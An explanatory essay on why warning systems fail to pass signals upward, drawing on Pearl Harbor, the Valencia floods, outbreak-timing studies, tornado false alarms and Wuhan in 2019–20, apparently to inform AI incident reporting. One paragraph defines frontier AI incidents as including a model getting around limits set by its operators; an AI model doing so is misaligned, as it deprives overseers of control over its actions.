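# Why official early warning systems fail to escalate, and what AI incident reporting should learn

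## The steps between detecting a danger and warning of it

An early warning system is a set of instruments, people and rules meant to give notice of a danger while there is still time to act. Governments run such systems for epidemics, storms, tsunamis, air raids and failing banks, and some now also require the companies that build advanced AI to report dangerous incidents. When such a system fails, somebody has often seen the danger, and the problem is escalation, which means passing an observation to someone with the authority to warn others or to intervene.

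At 7:02 on the morning of 7 December 1941, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott picked up a large group of aircraft 137 miles north of the US Army radar station at Opana, on the north shore of Oahu in Hawaii. Four minutes later Elliott telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where staff plotted radar contacts and sent out fighters to meet hostile ones. The plotters had just gone off duty, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. The officer in the room, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, took the aircraft for American B-17 bombers due from the mainland and told the radar crew not to worry. The Japanese attack began at 7:50.

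Tyler was on his second shift and had received no training beyond a brief orientation, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*. A friend had told him that a local radio station played Hawaiian music nonstop whenever bombers were flying in, to guide them. He had heard it on his drive to work, so he had reason to think bombers were on their way. Every board of inquiry that questioned him found that he had not been negligent.

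### Five steps

Whatever its subject, a warning system has to get through five steps.

| Step | What goes in | Who handles it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Instrument readings, or things people notice | A radar operator, a doctor, a bank examiner, an engineer | A signal |
| Classify | The signal and whatever else is to hand | A duty officer, a laboratory, an analyst | A judgement of what the signal probably is and how serious |
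| Report | That judgement and the written rules on reporting | The organisation that holds the signal | A message to a receiving body |
| Decide | The report, rival reports, the cost of acting | An official with authority | A choice to warn, to intervene, to ask for more or to wait |
| Warn or act | The decision | Emergency services, broadcasters, enforcement staff | An alert that people can follow, or a measure against the danger itself |

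In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. The radar operators at Opana reported the contact before anyone had worked out what it was, and Tyler, the only officer present, then classified it and decided what to do about it in a single step. The system had radar and a telephone line but almost nothing for the steps between detecting and reporting. Tyler later said of some earlier radar plots that morning that "we had no identification people on staff yet".

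A signal is an observation that may indicate a danger, before anyone knows whether it does. Most signals turn out not to indicate one, and their number depends on how the system's designers define them. *The practice of event-based surveillance* (2021), a guide for countries that want to detect outbreaks through informal sources such as village leaders, shopkeepers and newspapers, describes a pilot project meant to detect cholera. The project counted anyone who passed three abundant liquid stools in a day as a signal. One district produced 1,500 signals in a year, and investigators found no cholera behind any of them. A false alarm is a warning raised when no danger follows. These signals were not false alarms because the investigators checked them before anyone warned the public, but that meant looking into 1,500 cases of diarrhoea.

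The receiving body is the agency or office to which a report goes, and the reporting threshold is the written condition an event must meet before a report becomes compulsory. Thai law, for instance, requires a report within three hours for any of 13 dangerous diseases, including plague and Ebola, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026). With such a list, doctors don't have to estimate how bad things might get. But a new disease won't be on the list, so *The practice of event-based surveillance* recommends adding open-ended signals, such as health workers who fall ill after caring for patients.

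The last two steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. On 29 October 2024, Spain's national weather service raised its warning for heavy rain around Valencia to red at 7:36 a.m., Reuters reported. The regional government's alert reached mobile phones at 8:11 p.m. *Assessing the Public Service Role of News Reporting*, a review of that day's coverage, reports that the districts south of the city were already under water by then. More than 220 people died. In Europe, weather agencies issue forecasts, while local governments are mostly responsible for warning the public. A specialist told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that this division may have muddled the message in Valencia.

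The courts are still deciding who is responsible, and neither of the findings described here is a verdict. In March 2026 one court refused to try the former regional president because it found no evidence that he had broken the law, according to AFP's *Spain court rejects trial for ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods* (2026). In October the investigating judge saw "clear indications" that two senior emergency officials could have prevented deaths in one district, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios* (2026). Among the errors the judge identified were the officials' ignorance of their own powers, which is a fault in deciding, and the wording of the phone alert, which is a fault in warning.

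Valencia counts as a miss, meaning a real danger without a timely warning, because the alert went out too late. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the storm had weakened at noon, the same twelve and a half hours would have been a near miss, with no deaths and very likely no judicial investigation.

### Failing to detect and failing to escalate

Detection fails when no one in the system receives the signal, or when no one recognises it as one. Escalation fails when someone has the signal but it never reaches a person who could act, or reaches them and does not persuade them to act. In both cases the public hears nothing, but the remedies differ. Detection improves with more sensors, more laboratory capacity and better-trained observers, while escalation improves with clearer thresholds, a receiving body that everyone can name, and incentives that do not punish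 people for speaking up. A second radar station operating that morning would probably have given Tyler another contact to dismiss, and even a strict reporting law does not help when the doctor seeing the patient does not suspect the disease.

Public health offers unusually good evidence because several countries now time the steps separately. Their 7-1-7 target is to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health workers and officials detected 54% of the events on time and notified the authorities of 71% on time. Obstacles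 to detection arose mostly in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification was held up most often in district, city and state offices, and the most common obstacle was a failure to report.

Watakulsin and colleagues assessed 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Among events with usable dates, 85% met the detection target but only 73% met the one-day target for notification. The main cause of late detection was patients waiting before they saw a doctor, and the main cause of late notification was poor coordination between public health units. For dangerous and emerging diseases the pattern was reversed, with about seven in ten events meeting the detection target and about nine in ten meeting the notification target. The three-hour rule may explain some of this, and so may the fear that a suspected Ebola case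 provokes, but these figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

Escalation is not always the weak step, though. In Liberia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* records obstacles to notification in 15% of 134 events, compared with 57% for detection and 82% for early response. A campaign to speed up notification would make sense in Thailand but would not reduce most of Liberia's delays.

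### Three official systems, and AI

Disease reporting is the first of three official systems in which the later steps have gone badly wrong. Doctors and laboratories report listed diseases and unusual clusters of illness to public health offices, which investigate and can warn the public or order controls. The most important case is China's system, which had to deal with a new coronavirus in Wuhan at the end of 2019.

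Tsunami warnings have to go out within minutes. Seismometers register an earthquake, and a warning centre estimates whether a wave will follow. In many countries a separate civil protection office then orders the evacuation, so the message has to pass between institutions while the wave is already travelling, as happened in Chile in 2010.

Bank supervision is slow by comparison. Examiners review a bank's books and record its weaknesses, and their superiors decide whether to make the bank fix them, restrict it or close it. Most of this happens in private because a public alarm can start a run on the bank. Supervisors knew of problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023.

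A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier AI incident is, roughly, an event in which such a model causes or nearly causes serious harm, or in which the developer loses control of it, for example because thieves copy the model or it gets around limits set by its operators. Legal definitions vary. These incidents stand apart because one company usually detects, classifies and reports them, so an outside official comes in only at the fourth step and sees what the company has chosen or been obliged to send. Bank supervision is the closest parallel, but bank examiners can go in and look for themselves.

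### Signals, noise and the case that some failures are unavoidable

The modern study of warning failure begins with Pearl Harbor. Roberta Wohlstetter was a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, and Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, asked how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared. American intelligence was reading secret Japanese codes at the time. She concluded that the telling signals were scattered among agencies and buried in noise, a much larger mass of information that was irrelevant or pointed somewhere else. Before the attack, nothing distinguished the true signals from the rest. The book's foreword added a phrase that stuck, "poverty of expectations", meaning that officials prepare for the dangers they already have in mind. Tyler's morning fits this pattern, since there was already a harmless explanation for the true signal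 when it arrived. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 cited the book, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*.

If Wohlstetter is right, collecting more information can make things worse, because it adds noise along with signals. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that no organisational reform, including one that makes somebody responsible for putting the pieces together, can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers and reforms decay. He attributed the major failures less to analysts who overlook data than to leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, an appointed devil's advocate or new incentives for analysts, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while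 solving old ones.

One of his footnotes gives an example of a false alarm weakening a later warning. In May 1973, Israel's military command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had wrongly expected an attack in May. He complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he had lost his credibility over the false alarm and could not persuade his colleagues.

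Part of Betts's pessimism does not apply to hazards such as earthquakes, because it depends on an enemy who hides his plans and changes them when someone notices. Smaller organisational faults can also be fixed. In one Thai border region, officials traced the late detection of a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp to aid workers who were using the wrong channel to reach the local health staff, and the authorities quickly introduced a protocol for sharing data. But the points about leaders and lost credibility apply even without an enemy. Betts also wrote that analysis and decision are "interactive rather than sequential", which is a fair objection to any chain of steps, including the five above. People lower down learn what their superiors will believe, and this shapes what they report.

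### Hindsight, and the cases nobody studies

Nearly everything known about failed warnings comes from inquiries held after a disaster, by people who already know the outcome. The Army officers who questioned Lockard about Opana recognized this problem and asked him for what he actually remembered, "not colored by what has happened since", according to the transcript in the U.S. Congress's *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*. It is hard to set aside knowledge of the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to judge that the ending it had heard had been more likely all along.

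Studying only disasters also makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that a sign appears before nine disasters in ten and on one ordinary day in a hundred, and that disaster strikes on one day in ten thousand. Over ten thousand days, the sign will appear about a hundred times with no disaster following and about once before a real one. An investigator who reads only the disaster files will find the sign in nine out of ten and wonder how anyone could have ignored it, but the duty officer had already seen it about a hundred times when nothing followed. A study of Wuhan, Chile or Silicon Valley Bank can therefore find the desk where a signal stopped and the rule that stopped it, but researchers also need records of uneventful days to learn how many false alarms the same rule stopped.

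Successful warnings can drop out of the record. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, remarked in its introduction to an interview with Betts that foiled attacks far outnumber successful ones but get less attention. A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because he has lost surprise, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose standing. Betts also repeats a Foreign Office official's boast that, from 1903 to 1950, he denied every year that war was coming and was wrong only twice.

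The 7-1-7 studies partly avoid the bias of examining only failures, because they time outbreaks that officials handled well as well as ones they handled badly. But the five countries chose their 41 events partly for the data available, Thailand had complete dates for only 58% of its events, and neither study includes outbreaks that no one recorded.

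## Why the person who holds a signal often gains by waiting

A duty officer who has seen a sign a hundred times without anything happening will probably ignore it the next time, and he may be right to. That depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do, and who would suffer that harm, because the person who decides seldom bears all the consequences of either mistake.

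### The alarm threshold

Let p be the probability that a signal means real danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Anyone who raises the alarm will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so an alarm costs (1 − p) × F on average. Anyone who stays silent pays M with probability p, so silence costs p × M on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

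The fraction on the right is the alarm threshold, the probability of danger above which raising the alarm is worthwhile. The derivation assumes that a timely alarm prevents all the harm and that a correct alarm costs nothing. In practice, a flood still ruins houses after a warning, and an evacuation costs money even when the flood comes. M should therefore count only the harm that a warning would avert, minus the cost of responding to the warning.

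Suppose a false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%, so society gains from an alarm even if 98 in 100 such alarms prove false. Now suppose the official who must raise the alarm gets 1 unit of blame for either mistake, so that for him F equals M and the threshold is 50%. At a 10% probability of danger, society's expected harm is 10 if he stays silent and 0.9 if he raises the alarm. His own expected blame is 0.1 if he stays silent and 0.9 if he raises the alarm, so he stays silent, even if he is diligent and honest.

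His threshold may well be higher than 50%. People know who raised a false alarm, while the blame for a miss is spread over everyone who might have spoken, and an inquiry may clear them all, as the boards after Pearl Harbor cleared Tyler. An official who expects only a quarter of the blame for a miss has a threshold of 80%. But just after a notorious disaster, an official may fear a miss so much that he sounds the alarm when the probability is too low for society to want one.

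### Waiting for more evidence

Officials can usually wait for a laboratory result or a second reading before deciding whether to raise an alarm. Suppose tomorrow's evidence will settle the matter. Waiting removes the risk of a false alarm, but if the danger is real, it also allows a day of avoidable harm, D. Raising the alarm today is better when p exceeds F/(F + D), the same formula with the harm from a day's delay in place of the harm from a miss.

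If waiting a day loses society 30 of the 100, the threshold for acting today is 1/31, or about 3%. If the answer will arrive in ten minutes and waiting for it loses only 0.05, the threshold is 95%, and nearly everyone should wait. So waiting is often right, and an official who asks for one more test may be doing the job well.

However, D falls on other people, such as the patients who catch the disease that day. Afterwards it is hard to say which infections happened because an official waited, so his own share of D is close to zero and his threshold for acting today is close to 100%. The next day's evidence usually doesn't settle the question, so he faces the same choice with the same incentives. A series of delays that each looked sensible can add up to a miss.

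### Why a good test still produces mostly false alarms

When real dangers are rare, most of the signals that even a good test flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 1 signal in 1,000 is real, and that a test catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 signals, 100 are real and 99,900 are not. The test flags 95 of the real ones and 4,995 of the others. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged signals, about 2%, are real.

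That is still above society's threshold of 1% in the earlier example, so society should want an alarm after one positive test. The official, whose threshold is 50%, will ask for another test. If a second, independent test is also positive, the probability rises to about 27%, still below his threshold. A third positive raises it to 87%, which is enough for him to raise the alarm. If each test takes a day, he acts two days later than society would have liked.

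Experience will tend to confirm this view. An officer who has handled 50 flagged signals has about a two in five chance of never having seen a real one. If he has seen only false alarms, he will have learned from honest observation to distrust the test, and his own record would give him no reason to think otherwise.

### Five superiors

Tyler was the only officer in the room, but in most organisations a signal has further to go. If it must pass five superiors, and each passes on eight signals in ten, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.8^5, or only about a third. Even if each passed on nine in ten, about four in ten would be lost along the way. And if each of the five holds a signal for a day, it arrives five days late.

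The calculation treats the five judgements as independent, and they usually aren't. If all five people judge the same evidence in the same way, whatever convinces the first will probably convince the others, and up to 80% of signals could get through. Dependence can also make things worse, because a junior who expects the third superior to scoff may never send the message. This is part of what Betts meant by calling analysis and decision interactive. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models people who choose how to interpret and remember signals that everyone can see, and who can end up in denial together, so five layers of review in such an organisation don't provide five independent opinions.

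A stronger objection is that superiors can know more than the people who report to them. A provincial epidemiologist can see that three districts have sent in the same odd report, and a doctor in one of those districts can't. Suppose that each superior passes on 95% of real signals but only half of the false ones. After five superiors, 77% of the real signals and 3% of the false ones remain, so even this well-informed chain loses nearly a quarter of the real ones. If 2% of the signals were real at the start, as in the last example, about a third of those that reach the top are real. If each superior instead passes on 80% of all signals, that share stays at 2% and two-thirds of the real signals are lost. How well superiors can tell real signals from false ones therefore matters at least as much as how many superiors there are, and nobody can measure that ability without following up the signals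 they stopped.

### Evidence that people hold back

So far this is a calculation of incentives, and people might behave better than it suggests. Psychologists have studied part of this question since 1970, when Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the "mum effect", a reluctance to pass on bad news. In their experiment, participants took a message telling another person to expect either good or bad news from home, and they were more willing to pass it on when the news was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the experiment was designed to separate the effect of bad news from other influences, including the relationship between the two people and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

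Later experiments make it less likely that people hold back bad news only to protect themselves. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. The finders, who were strangers with nothing to fear from the addressee, returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* compared how 309 participants delivered good and bad news face to face, by text message and by email. They were more reluctant to deliver bad news than good, whatever the channel, and their reluctance was more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient than with concern for how they would look.

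If that is right, a rule that protects messengers from punishment removes only some of their reluctance. But these experiments differ from a warning system in two ways. The news in them was plainly bad and concerned the recipient's private life, whereas a duty officer's signal is uncertain and receiving it is part of the superior's job.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss that they thought was important. Most people gave more than one kind of reason.

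| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

Punishment in the ordinary sense comes fourth. The belief that nothing will change deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can silence people who care a good deal. Suppose an employee minds a miss exactly as much as the embarrassment of a false alarm, and thinks that superiors act on one report in four. A wrong report is certain to embarrass the employee, but a correct one averts the harm only a quarter of the time, so the employee needs to be 80% sure of the problem before speaking up, rather than 50%. Morrison and See's later paper *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, which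 combined a laboratory experiment with surveys of healthcare workers and other employees, also gave a sense of powerlessness a key role.

Twenty-six of the 34 thought that colleagues knew of the same problem and were just as uncomfortable raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consulting firm. People who watch one another keep quiet don't make independent decisions, which matters for the chain of five superiors.

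These numbers are limited evidence. The interviewees were part-time business students who had volunteered, with a restaurant voucher as a prize. The interviewers asked them about times they had stayed silent, but nobody counted the times they had spoken up. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and people may be braver when lives depend on it, as in an outbreak or a dam leak.

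Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming fear or embarrassment. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers a firm that wants its workers to find things out but can't see how hard they try. The supervisor judges a worker's report by comparing it with their own opinion, so a worker who knows this does best by guessing that opinion and moving the report towards it. The firm can restore honesty by dropping incentive pay, but its workers then try less hard. Tyler's superiors would have had to reward a report that contradicted everything they expected that morning.

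Ewerhart and Schmitz replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can avoid the dilemma by making the worker both try hard and tell the truth. The disagreement is about which contracts are available. In a health office or a regulator, pay and promotion often depend on a superior's general impression, so Prendergast's version seems more realistic there.

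In *Political Correctness*, the adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants and doesn't care about reputation for its own sake, but may still shade the advice now so that people will listen next time. Elazar's loss of credibility over the alarm of May 1973 shows why an adviser might worry about this.

Official statistics are harder evidence, because they don't rely on what people say about themselves. In 2004 China began setting provinces annual limits on accidental deaths, known as "death ceilings", to make local officials improve safety. Exceeding a ceiling could hold back an official's promotion. The American Economic Association interviewed Raymond Fisman, who studied the programme with Yongxiang Wang, in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). Fisman and Wang found that reported death totals bunched just below the ceilings and dropped off sharply above them.

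Some of this may reflect real effort, as officials close to their limit could have shut dangerous mines for the rest of the year. But accidents are too unpredictable for officials to stop them at an exact number, and Fisman and Wang read the jump as a sign of manipulation. The officials were counting deaths, so they had no doubt that more evidence could resolve, but one more reported death could lose them a promotion. The programme may still have improved safety. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, although that fall is hard to interpret when the reports themselves are in question.

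### The harm that false alarms do

Reporting more has a drawback, because false alarms are expensive. The United States has measured this cost unusually well for tornadoes. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, which values that time at $2.7 billion a year. About three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms.

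False alarms may also lead to deaths if people stop listening to warnings, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested for it in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), using casualties from 1986 to 2004 and the share of warnings that had proved false in each area. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of notice mattered about equally. This suggests that the weather service's warning threshold was already about right, because accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or doing the reverse, would not have reduced casualties.

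Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so they could not see whether people had ignored the sirens. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) used a telephone survey to ask people whether they had taken protective action. It reached 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, and each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate lowered the odds by about 2%. Yet nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were very rare where they lived, and their perceptions had no relation to the real rate. It is odd that people would respond to a rate they can't perceive. Only 11% of the sampled numbers produced an interview, and the researchers urged caution.

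Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. In four online surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States, the actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or other precautions. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. But a moderate effect would have been hard to detect, because false alarm rates varied little between places. In the counties where these people lived, an average of about 87% of warnings had been false, and for roughly three people in ten the figure was 100%.

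Other research is just as divided. In a laboratory experiment on whether to salt icy roads, participants who received more false alarms were moderately less likely to trust and follow the advice, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Lim and colleagues cite the same research as finding that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in the Kyushu region of Japan, those who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues saw. A briefing note by Mackie (2023) distinguishes a single false alarm, which usually does little damage if people understand why it happened, from repeated ones.

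The effect is probably real but modest, and it varies with how people hear about the false alarm. It justifies a higher threshold than the simple formula gives. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. As long as that rate stays fixed, the threshold doesn't move, because a warning makes no difference to people who ignore it. If each false alarm lowers the rate, the forecaster should wait for a somewhat higher probability. As a rough guide, if lost trust made a false alarm in the earlier example five times as harmful, society's threshold would rise from about 1% to about 5%. The official's 50% would be justified only if one false alarm did as much harm as one miss.

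Agencies can change their warning thresholds quickly. After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the US weather service faced calls for fewer false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) shows that forecasters issued advance warnings for about 70% of tornadoes in 2011, but for only about 50% from 2013 to 2016. The average notice for those tornadoes fell from around 19 minutes to less than 16. Forecasters had become no worse at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, but they were requiring more evidence before they warned. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, hardly changed.

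Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, so the change may have led to few deaths, and Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that reducing false alarms had merit. But Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated the losses from the two kinds of error, and without F and M, nobody could have calculated where the threshold belonged. After a miss, agencies often face pressure to lower the threshold. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) recommends that they assess the risk of warning fatigue before doing so in response to a major event.

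These studies concern warnings to the public, so their lesson does not carry over unchanged to reports inside an organisation. Telling a superior is far less disruptive than sounding a siren, so the threshold for it should be much lower. If a specialist's check counts as a loss of 0.05 on the scale where a miss counts as 100, the threshold for asking for one is about 0.05%. Even an untested signal with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real is then worth passing on. The limit is the specialist's time. At an hour per signal, finding one real danger among 1,000 signals would take about half a working year. Screening the signals first with the test from the earlier example would cut this to about 54 hours, but one real danger in twenty would never reach the specialist.

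## China's direct reporting system and the approvals that disabled it

Since 2004, hospitals in China have had a computer system that can alert national specialists to a puzzling case within hours, long before anyone has to warn the public. In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, began admitting patients with unexplained pneumonia. The first of those cases went into the system on 3 January 2020, four days after the head of the national disease control centre learned of the outbreak from social media.

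### What SARS exposed

Until the mid-1980s, Chinese counties mailed in monthly totals of infectious disease, which took 30 to 40 days to reach the health ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers later sped this up, but the figures still had to pass through every level of government. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new coronavirus disease, killed 349 people in China in 2002 and 2003. According to *Beyond pilotitis*, the list of reportable diseases was so short that local governments had no legal duty to report the "atypical pneumonia" that doctors were diagnosing, and a province needed the ministry's permission to announce an epidemic.

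The new system started on 1 January 2004. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the national centre, told a reporter for South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* (2020) that it cost 730 million yuan. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) describes how a report travels. Doctors can't use the system themselves, so they tell the hospital's public health department, which enters the case online. The system then alerts the district's disease control centre and adds the record to a database. City, provincial and national health officials can all open the record without anyone forwarding it, so in principle nobody can hold it back.

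Hospitals also have a time limit for reporting after diagnosis, which is two hours for the most serious diseases, including SARS, and 24 hours for the others, according to *Epidemiological features and trends in the mortality rates*. In 2013 the health minister told legislators that the average time for a report to move up through the levels of the system had fallen from five days to four hours, a figure quoted by Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, in The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes*. But those four hours were counted from detection and diagnosis, so the figure doesn't indicate how quickly a hospital would report a disease that nobody could yet diagnose.

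### A category for diseases without a name

Such diseases have their own category, "pneumonia of unknown etiology", or unknown cause. It covers patients who have a fever above 38 °C, signs of pneumonia on a chest scan, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. According to *Chinese Crisis Decision Making* (Swaine, 2020), the hospital has to gather its experts within twelve hours and report at once if they still can't identify the disease. More than five such cases in one area should automatically bring investigators, according to *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021).

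The category proved useful in the spring of 2013, when people in eastern China began to fall ill with H7N9, a bird flu virus that doctors had not seen in humans before. *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* (Xiang, Havers and colleagues, 2013) reports that it identified 94 of the 127 laboratory-confirmed cases by 3 May. The authorities had made reporting easier by sending samples straight to local laboratories, without waiting for expert committees, and by no longer requiring doctors to wait for antibiotics to fail. Hospitals sent in 1,118 reports in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous nine years. With so many people tested, officials could also tell that closing live-poultry markets had probably worked. In three cities, the share of reported patients who had H7N9 fell from 21% in the week before the closures to 2% in the second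 week after.

The same data show that the whole country usually sent in fewer than ten reports in an ordinary month, and that the number rose only during outbreaks doctors already knew about. In 2013 the 21 provinces without H7N9 had 57% of the population but sent in 10% of the reports, although unexplained pneumonia was presumably about as common there. The category was therefore good for counting cases of a disease doctors knew to look for, but finding a first case was harder, and the 2013 experience gave little evidence that hospitals would do it.

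In March 2019 Gao Fu (George Gao), the director of China's disease control centre, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. That July more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill about a feverish traveller arriving from abroad, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2020.

### December 2019

According to a leaked internal report, local disease control offices in Wuhan had counted 25 cases of the strange pneumonia by 30 December, the first of whom fell ill on 12 December. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, had seen a patient on 16 December whose fever did not respond to medicine. Doctors at several hospitals were calling their local offices about clusters of three or seven patients, many of them linked to the Huanan seafood market.

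China's official account, a government white paper published in full by China Daily as *Fighting Covid-19* (2020), begins on 27 December, when a hospital reported cases to a district disease control centre. In Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020), the political scientist Dali Yang pointed out that the Hubei authorities later gave an award to Zhang Jixian, the respiratory doctor behind that report, but dated her report to 29 December.

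Meanwhile, samples from patients had gone to private laboratories. Shen describes this as a decision by the Wuhan and Hubei governments to bypass the reporting system. Swaine attributes it to local doctors, who may simply have wanted a diagnosis. The published evidence doesn't settle whether this was concealment or ordinary medicine. The laboratories reported that the cause was probably SARS, something like SARS, or a new coronavirus.

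On 30 December the Wuhan health commission, the city government's health department, sent hospitals two urgent notices. It told them to report recent cases of unexplained pneumonia by email to the commission itself by four that afternoon, and cautioned them against releasing information without permission. Both notices were online within hours.

The same day, Ai circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red on a patient's laboratory report and sent a photograph to colleagues. The photograph reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who told former classmates in a private chat group that there were seven cases of SARS linked to the market. In a second message, he added that the cause was a coronavirus whose type was still under investigation, according to Human Rights in China.

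The national centre learned of the outbreak that evening, when Gao came across the commission's leaked notices in group chats. The notices told hospitals to report to somebody other than the national centre. Gao called the head of Wuhan's disease control centre, learned that the city had far more cases than the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, the country's health ministry. The ministry's first team of experts was in Wuhan the next morning.

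The disciplinary committee at Ai's hospital severely reprimanded her. She later told a Chinese magazine that she regretted not having kept "screaming out at the top of my voice". On 3 January the police made Li sign a letter that called his message illegal. He caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 34, to great public anger. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) recounts that in March the national anti-corruption agency found the police had issued the letter improperly, but an accompanying state news release also blamed "hostile forces" for turning him into an anti-system hero. The Wuhan police withdrew the letter, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers, China Daily reported.

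### January 2020

The table shows the numbers Wuhan announced alongside other events of those weeks. The details come from the white paper, Lv and colleagues, Liu and the NZ Herald.

| Date | Wuhan's announced count | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 27 cases | The first expert team arrives, and China informs the World Health Organization |
| 3 January | 44 cases | Some early cases enter the reporting system, and Wuhan narrows the criteria for confirming one |
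| 5 January | 59 cases | The city rules out SARS |
| 6–10 January | No update | Wuhan holds its annual political meetings, and a second expert team arrives on the 8th |
| 11–17 January | 41 confirmed cases, none new | Hubei holds its annual political meetings |
| 18 January | 4 new cases | A third expert team arrives, and a housing estate holds a large New Year banquet |
| 19 January | 17 new cases | The third team concludes that the virus spreads between people |
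| 20 January | 136 new cases | The team's leader, Zhong Nanshan, announces that conclusion |
| 23 January | | Wuhan closes its airports and railway stations to departing travellers |

Under the early January criteria, hospitals could count a patient only if that person had been to the seafood market or in close contact with another patient who had. According to a report that Swaine cites, officials were to explain the criteria only by telephone, by voice message or in person, so there would be little on paper. Lv and colleagues describe the market rule as the city's change to the national experts' protocol.

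The second expert team visited six hospitals with local officials and repeatedly asked whether any doctors or nurses had fallen ill, because infected staff would have been strong evidence of spread between people. The answer each time was no, which was false, as an anonymous member of the team later told reporters. On 10 January the experts asked the city to announce its more than 100 suspected cases. The city announced only the 41 that laboratories had confirmed, according to a doctor who attended the meeting and spoke to Liu.

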